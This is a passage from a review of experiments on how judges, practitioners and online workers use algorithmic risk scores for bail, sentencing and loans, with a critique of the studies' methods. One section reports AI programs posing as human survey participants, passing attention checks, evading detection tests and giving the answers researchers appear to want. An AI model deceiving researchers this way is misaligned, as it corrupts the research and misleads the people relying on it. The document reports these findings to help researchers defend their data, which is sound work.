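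| Practice cases with outcomes before the first score | None | 14 |

Fogliato and colleagues included race in their model because every model they built without it overestimated the risk of white offenders relative to Black offenders. They told participants that the instrument had all the information in the profile, plus more detail about past crimes. Participants who believed race or earlier arrests helped predict re-arrest therefore had no reason to adjust the score for them again.

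Green and Chen's participants could see each defendant's race, which the instrument did not use. In the data behind the instrument, 33.1% of Black defendants and 25.6% of white defendants missed court or were arrested again. The instrument captured some of this difference through defendants' records, but if it missed the rest, the bonus gave participants a financial reason to adjust for race themselves. That would not make the adjustment fair. A court may reject the use of race even where it improves predictions, and arrests partly reflect how the police treat different groups.

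If this explanation is right, leaving race out of an instrument may encourage the people who use it to consider race themselves. Neither team tested this directly. A direct test would give participants identical scores and tell only some of them that the instrument had taken race into account. The practice cases are another possible explanation, since they gave Fogliato and colleagues' participants a chance to correct mistaken beliefs before seeing any scores.

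In their experiment, the score influenced predictions about Black and white offenders equally, but the error rates differed. With the score available, participants predicted re-arrest for 70% of Black offenders and 51.8% of white offenders, while the actual re-arrest rates among all the offenders in the data were 51% and 37.1%. Participants wrongly predicted re-arrest for 60.7% of the Black offenders who were not re-arrested and 46.5% of the white offenders who were not. They missed 21.3% of the Black offenders who were re-arrested and 39.0% of the white offenders who were.

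When judged by calibration, however, participants overestimated white offenders' risk more, because Black offenders were re-arrested more often than white offenders who had been given similar probabilities. The two results are compatible because re-arrest rates differed between the groups. If participants correctly gave more Black offenders high risk estimates, more of the Black offenders who were never re-arrested would also have received high estimates.

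### Following advice that fits a stereotype

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc use the term selective adherence for following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the person's group. People might treat a human expert's advice this way too. They tested this in *Human AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), with predictions about teachers' performance instead of crime.

In Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's first experiment, participants saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. The prediction came from either an algorithm or a human expert. They found no evidence of automation bias, which they defined as deferring to the algorithm more than to the expert. This definition is narrower than the usual one, so participants may still have followed wrong advice from both sources.

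Their second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Green and Chen similarly found that unfavourable advice, in their case a high risk score, had more influence when the defendant was Black.

The bias did not differ significantly between advice from the algorithm and advice from the human expert. This suggests that the bias lies in how people treat advice about a stereotyped group, whether the advice comes from a person or an algorithm. If so, replacing a colleague's opinion with an algorithm's prediction would neither cause nor solve the problem. The risk experiments could not make this comparison because they had no human adviser.

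The third experiment recruited civil servants. They, too, showed no extra deference to the algorithm, but unlike the earlier participants, they did not follow advice selectively. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think a recent scandal had made officials more aware of discrimination and biased algorithms. That is plausible, but civil servants may also be better at ignoring stereotypes because of their training, or they may have answered more carefully because they guessed the purpose of the study. The experiment can't separate these explanations because both the participants' occupation and the timing differed from the earlier experiments.

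### Race and risk scores in Kentucky's courts

Since 2011, Kentucky has required judges to consider a risk assessment when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Studies disagree about how this affected racial disparities. Green and Chen, reviewing earlier work for their 2018 experiment, describe an analysis that found no effect. But they cite Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) as evidence that judges' use of the assessment increased racial disparities in pretrial outcomes.

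Judges could easily use the instrument selectively. It recommended immediate release without payment for 90% of defendants, but the share whom judges released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back towards its earlier level. When judges reject most recommendations for release, their choice of which to accept can create a gap between groups even if the instrument treats the groups equally. Suppose it recommends release for 90 of 100 Black defendants and 90 of 100 white defendants. If judges accept 30 of these recommendations for Black defendants and 40 for white defendants, a gap of 10 percentage points opens between the groups.

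The statewide gap in release rates between white and Black defendants could widen after 2011 even if each judge treated the two groups alike. This could happen if judges who mostly see white defendants followed the recommendations more than other judges did. To detect disparate interactions, researchers need to compare how the same judge responds to the same score for defendants of different races. An analysis from Broward County, which Green and Chen also cite, comes closer to this comparison. It found that judges penalised Black defendants more harshly than white defendants for moving into a higher risk category.

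### What about income?

The bail and re-arrest experiments can't show whether income changes how people use the score, because their profiles did not mention it. Fogliato and colleagues explain that such studies deliberately leave out facts that would probably affect a judge's decision but not a prediction of re-arrest, such as whether the defendant can afford bail.

Green and Chen's loan task showed each applicant's income, which the instrument also used to calculate the score. Someone who raised the estimate because an applicant was poor would therefore count income twice, just as participants on the bail task counted earlier convictions twice. But Green and Chen limited their analysis of disparate interactions to race and did not report whether high scores influenced predictions more when applicants were poorer. To find out, they could compare poorer and richer applicants whose scores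 exceeded the average unaided prediction by the same amount. They would also need to allow for credit history and loan size, because poorer applicants may differ in those too.

Such a test would still cover only predictions. A judge could estimate the same risk for a poor defendant and a rich one and set the same bail for both, and the poor defendant might stay in jail because he couldn't pay it.

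## How much can experiments with online workers show?

Nearly all the results so far on bail, re-arrest and loans come from people who made predictions on a website for a few dollars. How well these results apply to courts and lenders depends on who the participants were, how carefully they worked, and how closely their task resembled a real decision.

### Why researchers hire online workers

Most of the samples came from Mechanical Turk, where a researcher posted a task and a price, and any worker who met the researcher's conditions could take it. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026) describes relying on the site for full-time work, although most of the work was underpaid. Typical tasks paid a few cents each, according to Mint's *Amazon shuts down Mechanical Turk* (2026).

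Researchers chose workers mainly by their record on the site. Fogliato and colleagues accepted only workers in the United States who had completed more than 500 approved tasks, had an approval rate above 90%, and had not tried the survey before. An approval rate is the share of a worker's past tasks that clients accepted. A high rate shows that a worker usually does acceptable work, but it doesn't measure how well they judge risk.

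Researchers can learn things from online experiments that they can't learn from court records. When a court adopts an instrument, it often changes other rules at the same time, so a later change in jail rates may have several causes. An experimenter can randomly decide who sees the score and keep everything else the same. A real defendant usually goes before one judge, while a dozen online workers can assess the same profile. The experimenter can also choose past cases with known outcomes and check every prediction against them.

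Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, point out that studies of real courts come after an instrument has affected many people. An experiment with laypeople can reveal some problems before anyone adopts the instrument.

### Who is left after screening?

About 900 of the 1,438 workers who tried the survey by Fogliato and colleagues failed an attention check. The checks looked like ordinary profiles, but one sentence in the middle stated whether police had re-arrested the offender. Anyone whose yes/no answer contradicted that sentence had to leave and couldn't try again. The researchers also removed fewer than ten people who had answered at least one case in under a second, leaving 531 participants.

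The checks removed many careless people, but some probably got through. Someone who doesn't read the planted sentence has a one-in-two chance of passing each check, and so a one-in-eight chance of passing all three. If everyone who failed was answering without reading the planted sentences, then about 1,030 people started out doing this and about 130 of them passed, which would be a quarter of the final sample. The true number could be lower, because careful people sometimes fail a check, or higher, because people who read only some of the profiles pass more often.

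If a quarter of the participants guessed and were right half the time, the rest must have been right about 60% of the time to produce the overall accuracy of 57.5%. Carelessness on this scale would make participants look somewhat worse at predicting than they are.

Screening also changes who remains. Of the 531 participants, 80% had a college degree and 63% were men, and their average age was 39. They were also patient enough to read 40 short profiles. Other studies screened less strictly, so two samples from the same website can differ a lot. Green and Chen's 2021 experiment required an approval rate of only 75% and kept 2,140 of 2,685 recruits, or 80%, compared with 37% in the re-arrest study.

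A more serious problem arises when researchers remove people after the experimental groups have started to see different screens. Suppose some participants get bored because they have to answer every question twice. They skim, fail an attention check, and the researchers remove them. Equally impatient people in the other group answer only once, so they stay alert and remain in the study. The people left in the first group are then more patient on average, which could cause a difference in results that looks like an effect of the screen.

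Two of the three checks in the re-arrest study came after this point, so the two-step group's predictions may have ended up closer to the score partly because the people left in it were more patient. The final groups' similar sizes, 271 and 260, suggest that the checks did not remove many more people from one than from the other, but the assignment procedure could have hidden a difference by steering new arrivals towards the smaller group.

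### Ten seconds a case

The people who passed the checks spent a median of 10 seconds on each assessment and an average of 15. Fogliato and colleagues acknowledge that participants often didn't read the whole profile or think carefully about their answers. They calculated that participants in earlier studies also spent less than about 15 seconds per defendant, based on the total times those studies reported.

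Total completion time can make participants look much more careful than they were. Workers took an average of 47 minutes between accepting the re-arrest task and submitting it, but they had the survey open for only 28 minutes. The 40 assessments took 11 minutes in the simultaneous group and 15 in the two-step group. On average, participants spent 12% of that assessment time on a single offender, probably because they had taken a break.

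Slower participants in the simultaneous group tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was only 0.3, and most of it came from people who rushed through the whole survey and did very badly. Correct predictions took no longer than wrong ones on average, perhaps because easy cases need little time.

This weak relationship makes sense because little of a profile helps with prediction. Dressel and Farid's formula with two features did nearly as well as COMPAS, so someone who glances at age and number of earlier offences has most of the useful information. Researchers therefore can't use accuracy to tell who worked carefully. Speed may still affect how people use the score. A participant with ten seconds has little time to consider whether the score already reflects a missed court date, and may count the missed date twice just because they are rushed. Judges often decide on bail quickly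 too, but they take minutes rather than seconds.

### Why 25 answers from one person are not 25 people

Each participant in the re-arrest study made 25 predictions with the score's help, which gave 6,775 predictions in the two-step group. These provide much less information than single predictions from 6,775 different people would. Someone who thinks all offenders are dangerous will give high answers throughout, so her last few answers add little information to her first few.

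Statisticians measure the loss with a figure called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of predictions per person, and ρ is the correlation between predictions from the same person. If ρ is 0, every prediction counts in full, and if ρ is 1, each person's 25 predictions count as one. With a modest correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so the 6,775 predictions are equivalent to about 1,990 independent ones.

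Fogliato and colleagues assumed that all predictions were independent, except a participant's first and revised answers about the same offender. People changed 10.2% of their yes/no answers after seeing the score, and on that assumption the margin of error is about 0.7 percentage points either way. If ρ, the correlation between answers from the same participant, were 0.1, the margin would be 1.3 points. A difference between the groups that only just met the researchers' threshold of p = 0.001 would then have a p-value of about 0.07. The researchers don't report ρ, so these figures only illustrate how much the assumption can matter.

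In their 2021 experiment, Green and Chen avoided this problem by using a model that accounted for how harsh or lenient each participant tended to be. It also accounted for differences between the people assessed and for changes over the course of the task.

### What do the payments reward?

Participants in the risk experiments earned more than the site's usual rates, averaging $12.70 an hour in the re-arrest study and $15.02 in the 2021 experiment. Fair pay may keep people from rushing, but it doesn't make a wrong prediction matter to them. They lose a few cents for a mistake, whereas a judge who releases a dangerous man may see the consequences reported in the newspaper.

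*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers on experiments in which online workers made decisions with help from AI. Of these, 83 mentioned a base payment, and 47 of those also mentioned a bonus. Most papers gave no reason for the amount, although a few cited the minimum wage or the platform's advice, and some didn't describe any payment scheme. Kaur and colleagues warn that money, rather than the apparent importance of the decision, can become participants' main motive.

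These gaps make experiments hard to compare. If participants in one study follow the score more than those in another, the cause could be the instrument or the bonus, and readers can't tell which if one of the papers doesn't explain its payments. There is some evidence that pay matters less than one might fear. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that paying for correct predictions didn't make people more responsive to advice, and Beck and colleagues found that a bonus made no meaningful difference to whether people caught errors. But both studies tested small sums, so they can't show how people behave when someone's career or freedom is at stake.

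Bonuses are also harder to design when participants make decisions instead of predictions, because a prediction can be checked against the outcome, but people can reasonably disagree about whether a 40% risk justifies jail. In the 2021 experiment, participants who predicted risk could earn up to $1 for accuracy, measured by the Brier score, while those who decided whether to jail someone received a flat $3.

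### Are the participants human?

Researchers worried about who was answering online surveys even before chatbots existed. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes people buying and selling Mechanical Turk worker numbers on Facebook. It also quotes a researcher who found that answers that looked automated came from people abroad who spoke little English. Limiting a task to workers in the United States does little to stop people who have bought American accounts, but a check hidden in a paragraph of English probably stops many of them.

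Attention checks work much less well against AI. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* explains that they were a defence against human inattention and misunderstanding, but language models have no trouble following instructions. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that completes surveys while posing as a person with a consistent age, education and income. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials. It could also infer what a researcher hoped to find and give answers that confirmed it. This is especially worrying for experiments because such answers can create the appearance of an effect that doesn't exist, unlike careless answers, which usually hide effects.

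In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that this demonstration proves less than it seems to. They distinguish between a person who asks a chatbot for help, a program that completes a survey after someone gives it the link, and a program that runs its own account on a survey platform without human help. Westwood demonstrated the second. The third would be much harder, because platforms such as Prolific check devices and track how accounts behave over time. The distinction is fair, but one of the reply's authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply.

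Surveys suggest that many participants get help from chatbots. Westwood cites a 2024 sample from Prolific in which 34.3% said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of Prolific participants tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open-ended question. Both figures concern written answers. Risk experiments mostly ask people to click a button or move a slider, so a chatbot would save them less work.

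The best evidence on automated participants comes from *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tried 12 detection tests on AI programs and on 211 people who took the survey in person, then used the five that AI programs often failed and people almost always passed. Only 2.4% of the in-person participants failed at least one of the five. On the seven online platforms, the share who did ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk, which the researchers reached through a recruitment company.

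The 41% comes from only 100 responses, some of which may have come from people who pasted in text found elsewhere. Even so, responses like these can change a study's results. Zhang and colleagues asked participants how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk, compared with 0.86 among in-person participants. After the researchers removed the suspicious responses, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person result.

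Random assignment doesn't solve the problem of AI programs among the participants, because it divides them between the groups along with the people. Suppose the score has an influence of 0.4 on people and 0.9 on AI programs, and one participant in five is a program. The experiment will measure an influence of 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.5, which is higher than the influence on people because it includes the programs' responses.

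The core experiments from 2018 to 2021 don't have this weakness, because they took place before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Their samples may have included careless or dishonest people, but not programs that could read a profile and pass for human. New experiments need tests that detect AI, and researchers will have to keep changing them. When Zhang and colleagues gave the designer of one program full knowledge of their tests, the tests never caught the program, although it cost $6.23 per survey to run and earned only $1.

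Repeating the old experiments has also become harder. Amazon's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026) confirms that the site closed permanently on 30 September 2026. If a new study on another platform gets a different result from Green and Chen's in 2018, the cause could be the different workers, eight more years of experience with AI, or undetected programs completing the tasks.

### Predicting re-arrest is not the same as sentencing

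Even attentive, well-paid participants would have had a narrower task than a judge. They predicted what an offender would do, while a judge at sentencing also has to consider how serious the crime was and what the victim has lost. Pennsylvania's sentencing guidelines depend mainly on two numbers, one for the gravity of the most serious current offence and one for the offender's record. Judges there must give written reasons for a sentence outside the recommended range.

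Fogliato and colleagues had the courts' real sentences for the offenders in their data, so they could test how much offence gravity mattered to judges, to participants and to the instrument. They fitted the same statistical model to each, with the offender's record held constant:

| What the model predicts | Coefficient for offence gravity | Change in the odds for each extra level of gravity |
|---|---|---|
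| The court jails the offender | 0.49 | +63% |
| The instrument predicts re-arrest | 0.08 | +8% |
| Participants predict re-arrest | 0.05 | +5% |

Over five levels of offense gravity, the odds that a court jails someone rise almost twelvefold, while the odds that participants predict re-arrest rise by less than a third.

Drug offences show the difference clearly. Courts jailed 68% of people charged with a drug felony and 21% of those charged with a drug misdemeanour, a less serious type of crime. Yet the two groups had almost the same re-arrest rates, 47% and 45%. Participants predicted re-arrest for 66% of the felony group and 59% of the misdemeanour group.

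Participants were right to give little weight to how serious the crime was, because seriousness has little to do with re-arrest. But it can matter a lot in sentencing, so a large change in predicted risk might have little effect on a sentence. If a judge has decided that a serious drug crime deserves prison, lowering her estimate of the defendant's risk from 60% to 45% may not change her decision.

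A score can also affect a case at other stages. Pennsylvania uses its instrument to decide when a judge should receive a fuller report on an offender. New Jersey uses one to help determine whether a defendant receives a summons or a warrant, and to inform the decision on release. None of the prediction experiments cover these uses.

### When a score changes how people weigh risk

Supporters of risk scores often assume that more accurate predictions will lead to better decisions. A score might also make people care more about risk and less about other things, such as a defendant's freedom. Green and Chen tested for this effect in May 2020 with 2,140 workers on Mechanical Turk. About half considered defendants awaiting trial, and the rest considered applications for government home improvement loans, which are meant to help people on low incomes.

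In each half, the researchers randomly assigned participants to see a score or not, and to make predictions or decisions. A quarter of participants each predicted the risk of 40 people. The others each made 30 decisions, either about jailing defendants or about approving loans. Within each half, all the profiles came from the same pool of 300.

The researchers used separate people for the two tasks because asking someone to estimate a risk would make her think about risk, which was the very effect they wanted to measure. The drawback is that they didn't know how risky each decision-maker thought a defendant was. They used the average prediction that other participants had made for the same defendant, with or without the score as appropriate. They then fitted this model:

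log-odds of jail = a + b × risk + c × score shown + d × risk × score shown

Risk is measured in units of 10 percentage points, and "score shown" is 1 for people who saw the score and 0 for everyone else. If the score changed only people's predictions, c and d should both be zero, because two defendants who seem equally risky should face the same chance of jail whether or not the decision-maker saw a score.

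For defendants, the estimates were a = −2.74, b = 0.60, c = −1.14 and d = 0.27. Without a score, a defendant with a perceived risk of 30% has log-odds of jail of −2.74 + 3 × 0.60 = −0.94, which is a 28% chance. With a score, they are −2.74 − 1.14 + 3 × (0.60 + 0.27) = −1.27, or a 22% chance. At a perceived risk of 60%, the chance of jail rises from 70% without a score to 79% with one. The score therefore made people more lenient towards defendants who seemed low-risk and harsher towards those who seemed high-risk.

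Participants who saw the score jailed slightly fewer defendants overall, 42.1% compared with 44.5%, but the gap between the jail rates of Black and white defendants grew from 8.8 to 10.4 percentage points. Green and Chen used simulations to estimate how much of the gap came from changes in how people weighed risk, and attributed 1.9 points to them. The very small p-value for this estimate is misleading because it comes from comparing 1,000 simulated runs under each assumption. Running more simulations would make it smaller without adding any evidence about people.

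For loans, seeing the score lowered the average predicted risk of default from 38.5% to 24.3% and made predictions more accurate. The rejection rate hardly changed (22.1% without the score and 23.1% with it), even though people thought applicants were much safer. The score also changed how people weighed risk. In the model, an applicant with a perceived risk of 30% has a 9% chance of rejection without a score and a 19% chance with one. In the simulations, rejections fell to 14.9% when the score changed only predictions, but rose to 23.2% when it also changed how people weighed risk.

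Participants who had seen a score and become more attentive to risk didn't seem to notice the change. They were less likely to say that decisions should depend on risk.

### Did the score really make people more cautious?

Green and Chen conclude that seeing the score made people more cautious, and report that their data rule out one alternative, that it made people more confident in their estimates. But the loan result has another possible explanation. Suppose a participant thinks an applicant is fairly safe but doesn't know how common default is, and estimates the risk at 38%. After seeing some scores, he learns that applicants like this usually get about 24%, and he starts writing that instead. He has learned which numbers to use, but he may be just as willing to lend as before. In the model, he would look more cautious, because he now rejects the same applicants at a lower stated risk.

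The bail result could be partly due to the averaging. Without a score, people probably disagree more about how risky a defendant is, so the average prediction is a poor guide to what any one decision-maker thinks. This alone would make decisions seem less closely related to risk. Showing everyone the same score makes their predictions more similar, so the relationship looks stronger even if nobody weighs risk differently.

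Asking some participants for both a prediction and a decision about the same person would help to separate these explanations, although answering the first question might affect their answer to the second. Seeing a score greatly lowered people's predictions of default but didn't increase the number of loans they approved. Whichever explanation is right, improving predictions doesn't guarantee a matching change in decisions.

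### Comparisons are more reliable than rates

That result is convincing because the groups differed only in what they saw. Careless participants would have been in every group, so they rarely create a difference, though they make a true one look smaller. If a quarter of participants ignore the screen, a real effect of 4 points will appear as 3. A clear difference between randomly assigned groups is therefore good evidence that the screen affected these participants, as long as the researchers didn't remove different kinds of people from each group. Finding no difference is weaker evidence that the screen had no effect, because carelessness may have hidden a small one.

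Rates measured in these experiments are much less likely to apply elsewhere. Green and Chen's override rate of 59.2%, for example, depends on a scale with 10-point steps, profiles of a few lines, and a bonus worth cents, and it would probably change if any of these did. So a court shouldn't expect its judges to override 59% of scores, or its racial gap to grow by exactly 1.9 points.

Even the direction of an effect can change with the task. Telling participants the outcome of each case improved their predictions of violent arrests in Lin and colleagues' study, but worsened predictions in Green and Chen's bail task. An effect found online should hold in court only if its cause is also present there. Making a prediction before seeing the algorithm's estimate helped online workers partly by bringing their predictions closer to the algorithm's, which were more accurate. That might not help a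 judge who has relevant information the algorithm lacks.

Experiments with laypeople can still disprove a general claim. One well-run experiment in which better predictions didn't lead to better decisions is enough to refute the claim that they necessarily do, whoever took part. Green and Chen propose starting with experiments like theirs, then testing professionals in the laboratory, and finally studying them at work. Under this plan, a problem among online workers would be a reason to investigate before a court adopts an instrument, but good results would not be enough to justify adopting it.

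## Do judges and other professionals respond in the same way?

*A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2022), conducted in Catalonia, compared professionals with online workers by giving both the same cases and the same score. The professionals revised their predictions more often. However, studies of working courts suggest that judges in several American states have made little use of the risk assessment instruments available to them in real cases. Both results can be right, because judges in court have information, duties and habits that participants in an online experiment lack.

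### The same cases for online workers and practitioners

Portela and colleagues used a version of RisCanvi, the instrument whose assessments Catalan prison officials confirm or modify. Professionals complete its 43 items from a prisoner's record and interviews, and 23 of those items are used to estimate the risk of violent reoffending. Experts originally chose each item's weight. The researchers replaced those weights with ones from a statistical model, which raised the AUC from 0.72 to 0.76.

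One study recruited 393 residents of Catalonia through Prolific in two rounds, and another 54 people chosen for their background. Twenty-five of the 54 were students or professionals in data science. The other 29 were four criminology students and 25 practitioners in fields such as psychology, criminology and social work, some of whom used RisCanvi in their jobs.

Everyone judged the same 11 cases, which the researchers had made by mixing facts from similar prisoners. For each case, participants saw the 23 items and estimated the risk that the person would return to prison for a new crime within two years. They then saw the instrument's estimate and could revise their own, except for a control group of online workers who never saw it. Before starting, everyone practised on three cases and learned their outcomes.

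In the first online round, the instrument did unusually badly on the chosen cases, with an AUC of 0.61. The researchers swapped two cases to raise this to 0.75, so the second round, with 146 online workers, is the better comparison. Some participants used a percentage scale, and others used a scale from 0 to 10 that ranked the person against other prisoners. The table shows how well each group ranked the cases, as an average AUC.

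| | Percentage, first answer | Percentage, revised | 0–10 rank, first answer | 0–10 rank, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, second round | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Data science students (14) | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Data science professionals (11) | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Criminology students (4) | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Practitioners (25) | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

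The practitioners gained most from seeing a percentage. Their average AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.77, close to the instrument's 0.75. When Portela and colleagues combined all the specialists who used percentages, the improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.026), and the specialists ended up more accurate than the online workers (p = 0.020). On the 0–10 scale, the specialists' improvement was not significant. The researchers compared many pairs of groups, so a few p-values of this size could be due to chance.

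The practitioners' first answers scored 0.64, no better than the 0.65 average of the 17 online workers in the control group. Online workers who knew they would see the instrument's estimate did worse on their first answers, at 0.58 and 0.61. Perhaps they put less effort into an answer they could change later. If so, part of the practitioners' initial lead over these workers reflects effort rather than knowledge.

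The practitioners also changed their minds more often. The 29 people with a criminology or prison background revised 37% of their predictions, compared with 26% for online workers and 13% for data scientists. These rates don't measure how far people moved, because someone who often makes small changes can end up further from the score than someone who occasionally adopts it. But if professional knowledge in itself made people resist a score, one would expect the practitioners to have revised less often than the other groups.

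Online workers were less accurate than the specialists but slightly more confident, at about 3.9 out of 5 compared with 3.5. Neither group's confidence changed much after they saw the instrument's estimate.

All these results depend on very few cases. Only three of the 11 people had reoffended, so each participant's AUC came from 24 comparisons between a reoffender and a non-reoffender. Each reoffender appeared in eight of them, so a group that happened to judge one reoffender well would look much more skilled than it was. Recruiting more participants would not solve this, because everyone saw the same cases.

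There were also few specialists, and many were probably not very experienced, since more than half of the 29 people with a criminology or prison background were 25 or younger. A later round added 14 professionals, whose first predictions were less accurate than the earlier group's. Across all the specialists, the average AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.71.

### Changing the inputs instead of the score

Thirteen of the specialists later discussed the experiment in small groups. The six who worked with Catalonia's justice department, mostly psychologists, objected to the case descriptions because RisCanvi's items allow only "yes", "maybe" or "no", which they thought too crude to describe a prisoner. The data scientists mostly accepted the descriptions.

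Some practitioners also said that when they complete RisCanvi at work, they sometimes "compensate" for a high rating on one item with a lower rating on another, so that the final score matches their own view. For example, if a psychologist thinks a prisoner's risk is medium but her ratings would produce a high score, she could change "yes" to "maybe" on an item about his attitudes to bring the score down to medium.

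Officials formally disagree with RisCanvi only 3.2% of the time, according to figures Agudo and colleagues cite. Some of that agreement may come from people adjusting the inputs until they get the score they want, which would make the official rate misleading. Participants in the online experiments couldn't do this because the researchers had fixed both the facts and the score. Nobody in the discussions measured how often it happens, so we don't know how much of the agreement it might explain.

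Participants disagreed about what counted as a high risk. Practitioners considered a risk above 30% high, while some data scientists did not consider even a 50% risk high. Two people could therefore accept the same score and still recommend different treatment for a prisoner.

The data scientists said that when they disagreed with the instrument, they usually moved halfway to its estimate. Practitioners sometimes did the same, but kept their own answer when they felt sure of it. Some practitioners thought they were using the real RisCanvi, although the instructions said otherwise. They may therefore have been willing to revise partly because they were used to working with RisCanvi, and practitioners might be more suspicious of a new instrument.

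None of the groups wanted a fully automated system. Practitioners thought the instrument was useful for training new staff and double-checking difficult cases, and that a team of experienced evaluators should use it together. The psychologists also worried that judges might disregard their reports in favour of the score.

### A randomised trial in a Wisconsin court

The strongest evidence about judges comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where researchers randomised whether a judge saw a risk assessment in real cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analysed the early results.

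The trial concerned the first court hearing after an arrest, when a judge decides whether to release the person while the case continues, and on what terms. The instrument was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses the person's age and eight other facts, mostly from their criminal history. It does not use race or gender. It gives separate scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime, and a yes/no warning about violent crime. A separate set of rules combines these with other considerations to recommend terms of release.

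Court staff calculated the PSA for every case. If the case number ended in an even digit, they gave the judge a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them; otherwise the judge received nothing from the PSA. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, and prosecutors couldn't know which number was coming next, so nobody could steer a particular defendant into one group.

The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. Sometimes the defence lawyer also described the defendant's job, family and how long they had lived in the area, and the prosecutor added details about the arrest or earlier crimes. The judge was free to ignore the PSA.

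The trial assigned cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Imai and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases from the first 12 months and followed each person for a year. The percentages below come from their counts. A signature bond requires only a signed promise to return to court, while a cash bond requires a deposit.

| | Judge did not see the PSA (943 cases) | Judge saw the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
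| Signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Smaller cash bond (up to about $1,000) | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| Larger cash bond | 11.2% | 11.9% |
| Missed court | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |

The PSA made almost no difference to the overall decisions or to what defendants did afterwards. But the margin of error for the share of signature bonds is about 4 percentage points. In Green and Chen's 2021 experiment, seeing a score made online participants 2.4 percentage points less likely to choose jail. The Dane County trial could easily have missed an effect of that size, so it doesn't show that judges respond less than online workers do.

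An average effect near zero can also hide changes that cancel out. A judge who used the PSA well might become more lenient with low-risk people and stricter with high-risk people, while setting the same number of cash bonds. Green and Chen saw online participants do something like this. Imai and colleagues checked for it by comparing decisions for people with the same PSA scores, but the overall differences were still small.

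The trial produced some suggestive evidence that the PSA had opposite effects for men and women. The share of women who received signature bonds was 79.1% without the PSA and 83.8% with it. For men, it was 73.6% without the PSA and 71.8% with it. The gap therefore grew from 5.5 points to 12, although the PSA doesn't use gender. The trial included only 400 women, however, and by a rough calculation the change in the gap could easily be due to chance.

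### Why a court trial can miss the score's influence

Judges tended to make stricter decisions in cases with higher PSA scores, whether or not they saw the scores. They could already consider many of the facts the PSA uses, so agreement between judges and the PSA is weak evidence that it influenced them.

Judges in the trial could see the PSA in about half of their cases, so they may have learned from it and applied the lesson to the other half, a problem that also complicates two-step experiments. For example, a judge who repeatedly saw low scores for older defendants might start treating all older defendants more leniently. Decisions in the two groups would then be similar even though the PSA had changed both. Randomizing by court or judge instead of by case would reduce this problem but would require many more courts or judges.

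The trial also can't produce an influence figure like the 0.37 or 0.61 from the online experiments, because the judge never wrote down a probability to compare with the score.

To find out whether the PSA improved decisions, Imai and colleagues needed to know more than whether someone committed a crime after release. Consider three people:

- Ana will stay out of trouble whatever the judge decides.
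- Ben will commit a crime if he is free on a signature bond, but not if he faces a cash bond.
- Carl will commit a crime in either case.

A cash bond is needlessly harsh for Ana, useful for Ben and useless for Carl. A helpful instrument would make judges more lenient with people like Ana and stricter with people like Ben. Nobody can see which group a real person belongs to, because each person receives only one decision. The researchers therefore estimated the effects for each group with a method called principal stratification. This method depends on assumptions about what else influenced the judge. Because the researchers didn't have some of what the lawyers said in court, they also checked how sensitive their results were to missing information.

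They concluded that the PSA's recommendations might be unnecessarily severe unless a court considers new crimes and missed hearings harmful enough. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a person is like Ben and a 70% chance that he is like Ana. Requiring cash does more good than harm only if the crime would be more than 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3, times as harmful as an unnecessary cash bond. A judge who overrides the recommendation may therefore accept the PSA's risk estimate but weigh these harms differently.

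### Kentucky and Virginia

Release figures in Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) imply that Kentucky judges often overrode their risk assessment instrument. The instrument recommended release without financial conditions for 90 of every 100 defendants, but judges released only 35 this way at first, and that share later declined. Even if all 35 were among the 90, judges rejected the recommendation for at least 55 of the 90, or 61%.

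That 61% measures something different from the similar figure of 59.2% in Green and Chen's June 2018 experiment. An online participant who saw a score of 40% and answered 50% counted as overriding it, even though that difference might not have changed a release decision.

Kentucky had no randomly chosen group of judges who worked without the instrument, so other changes in the courts could have affected release rates. But the initial rise probably would not have faded if the instrument had permanently changed judges' habits. Noti and Chen's online participants gave a score less weight when they saw it for every defendant. Something similar may have happened in Kentucky, but we can't tell from the release rates.

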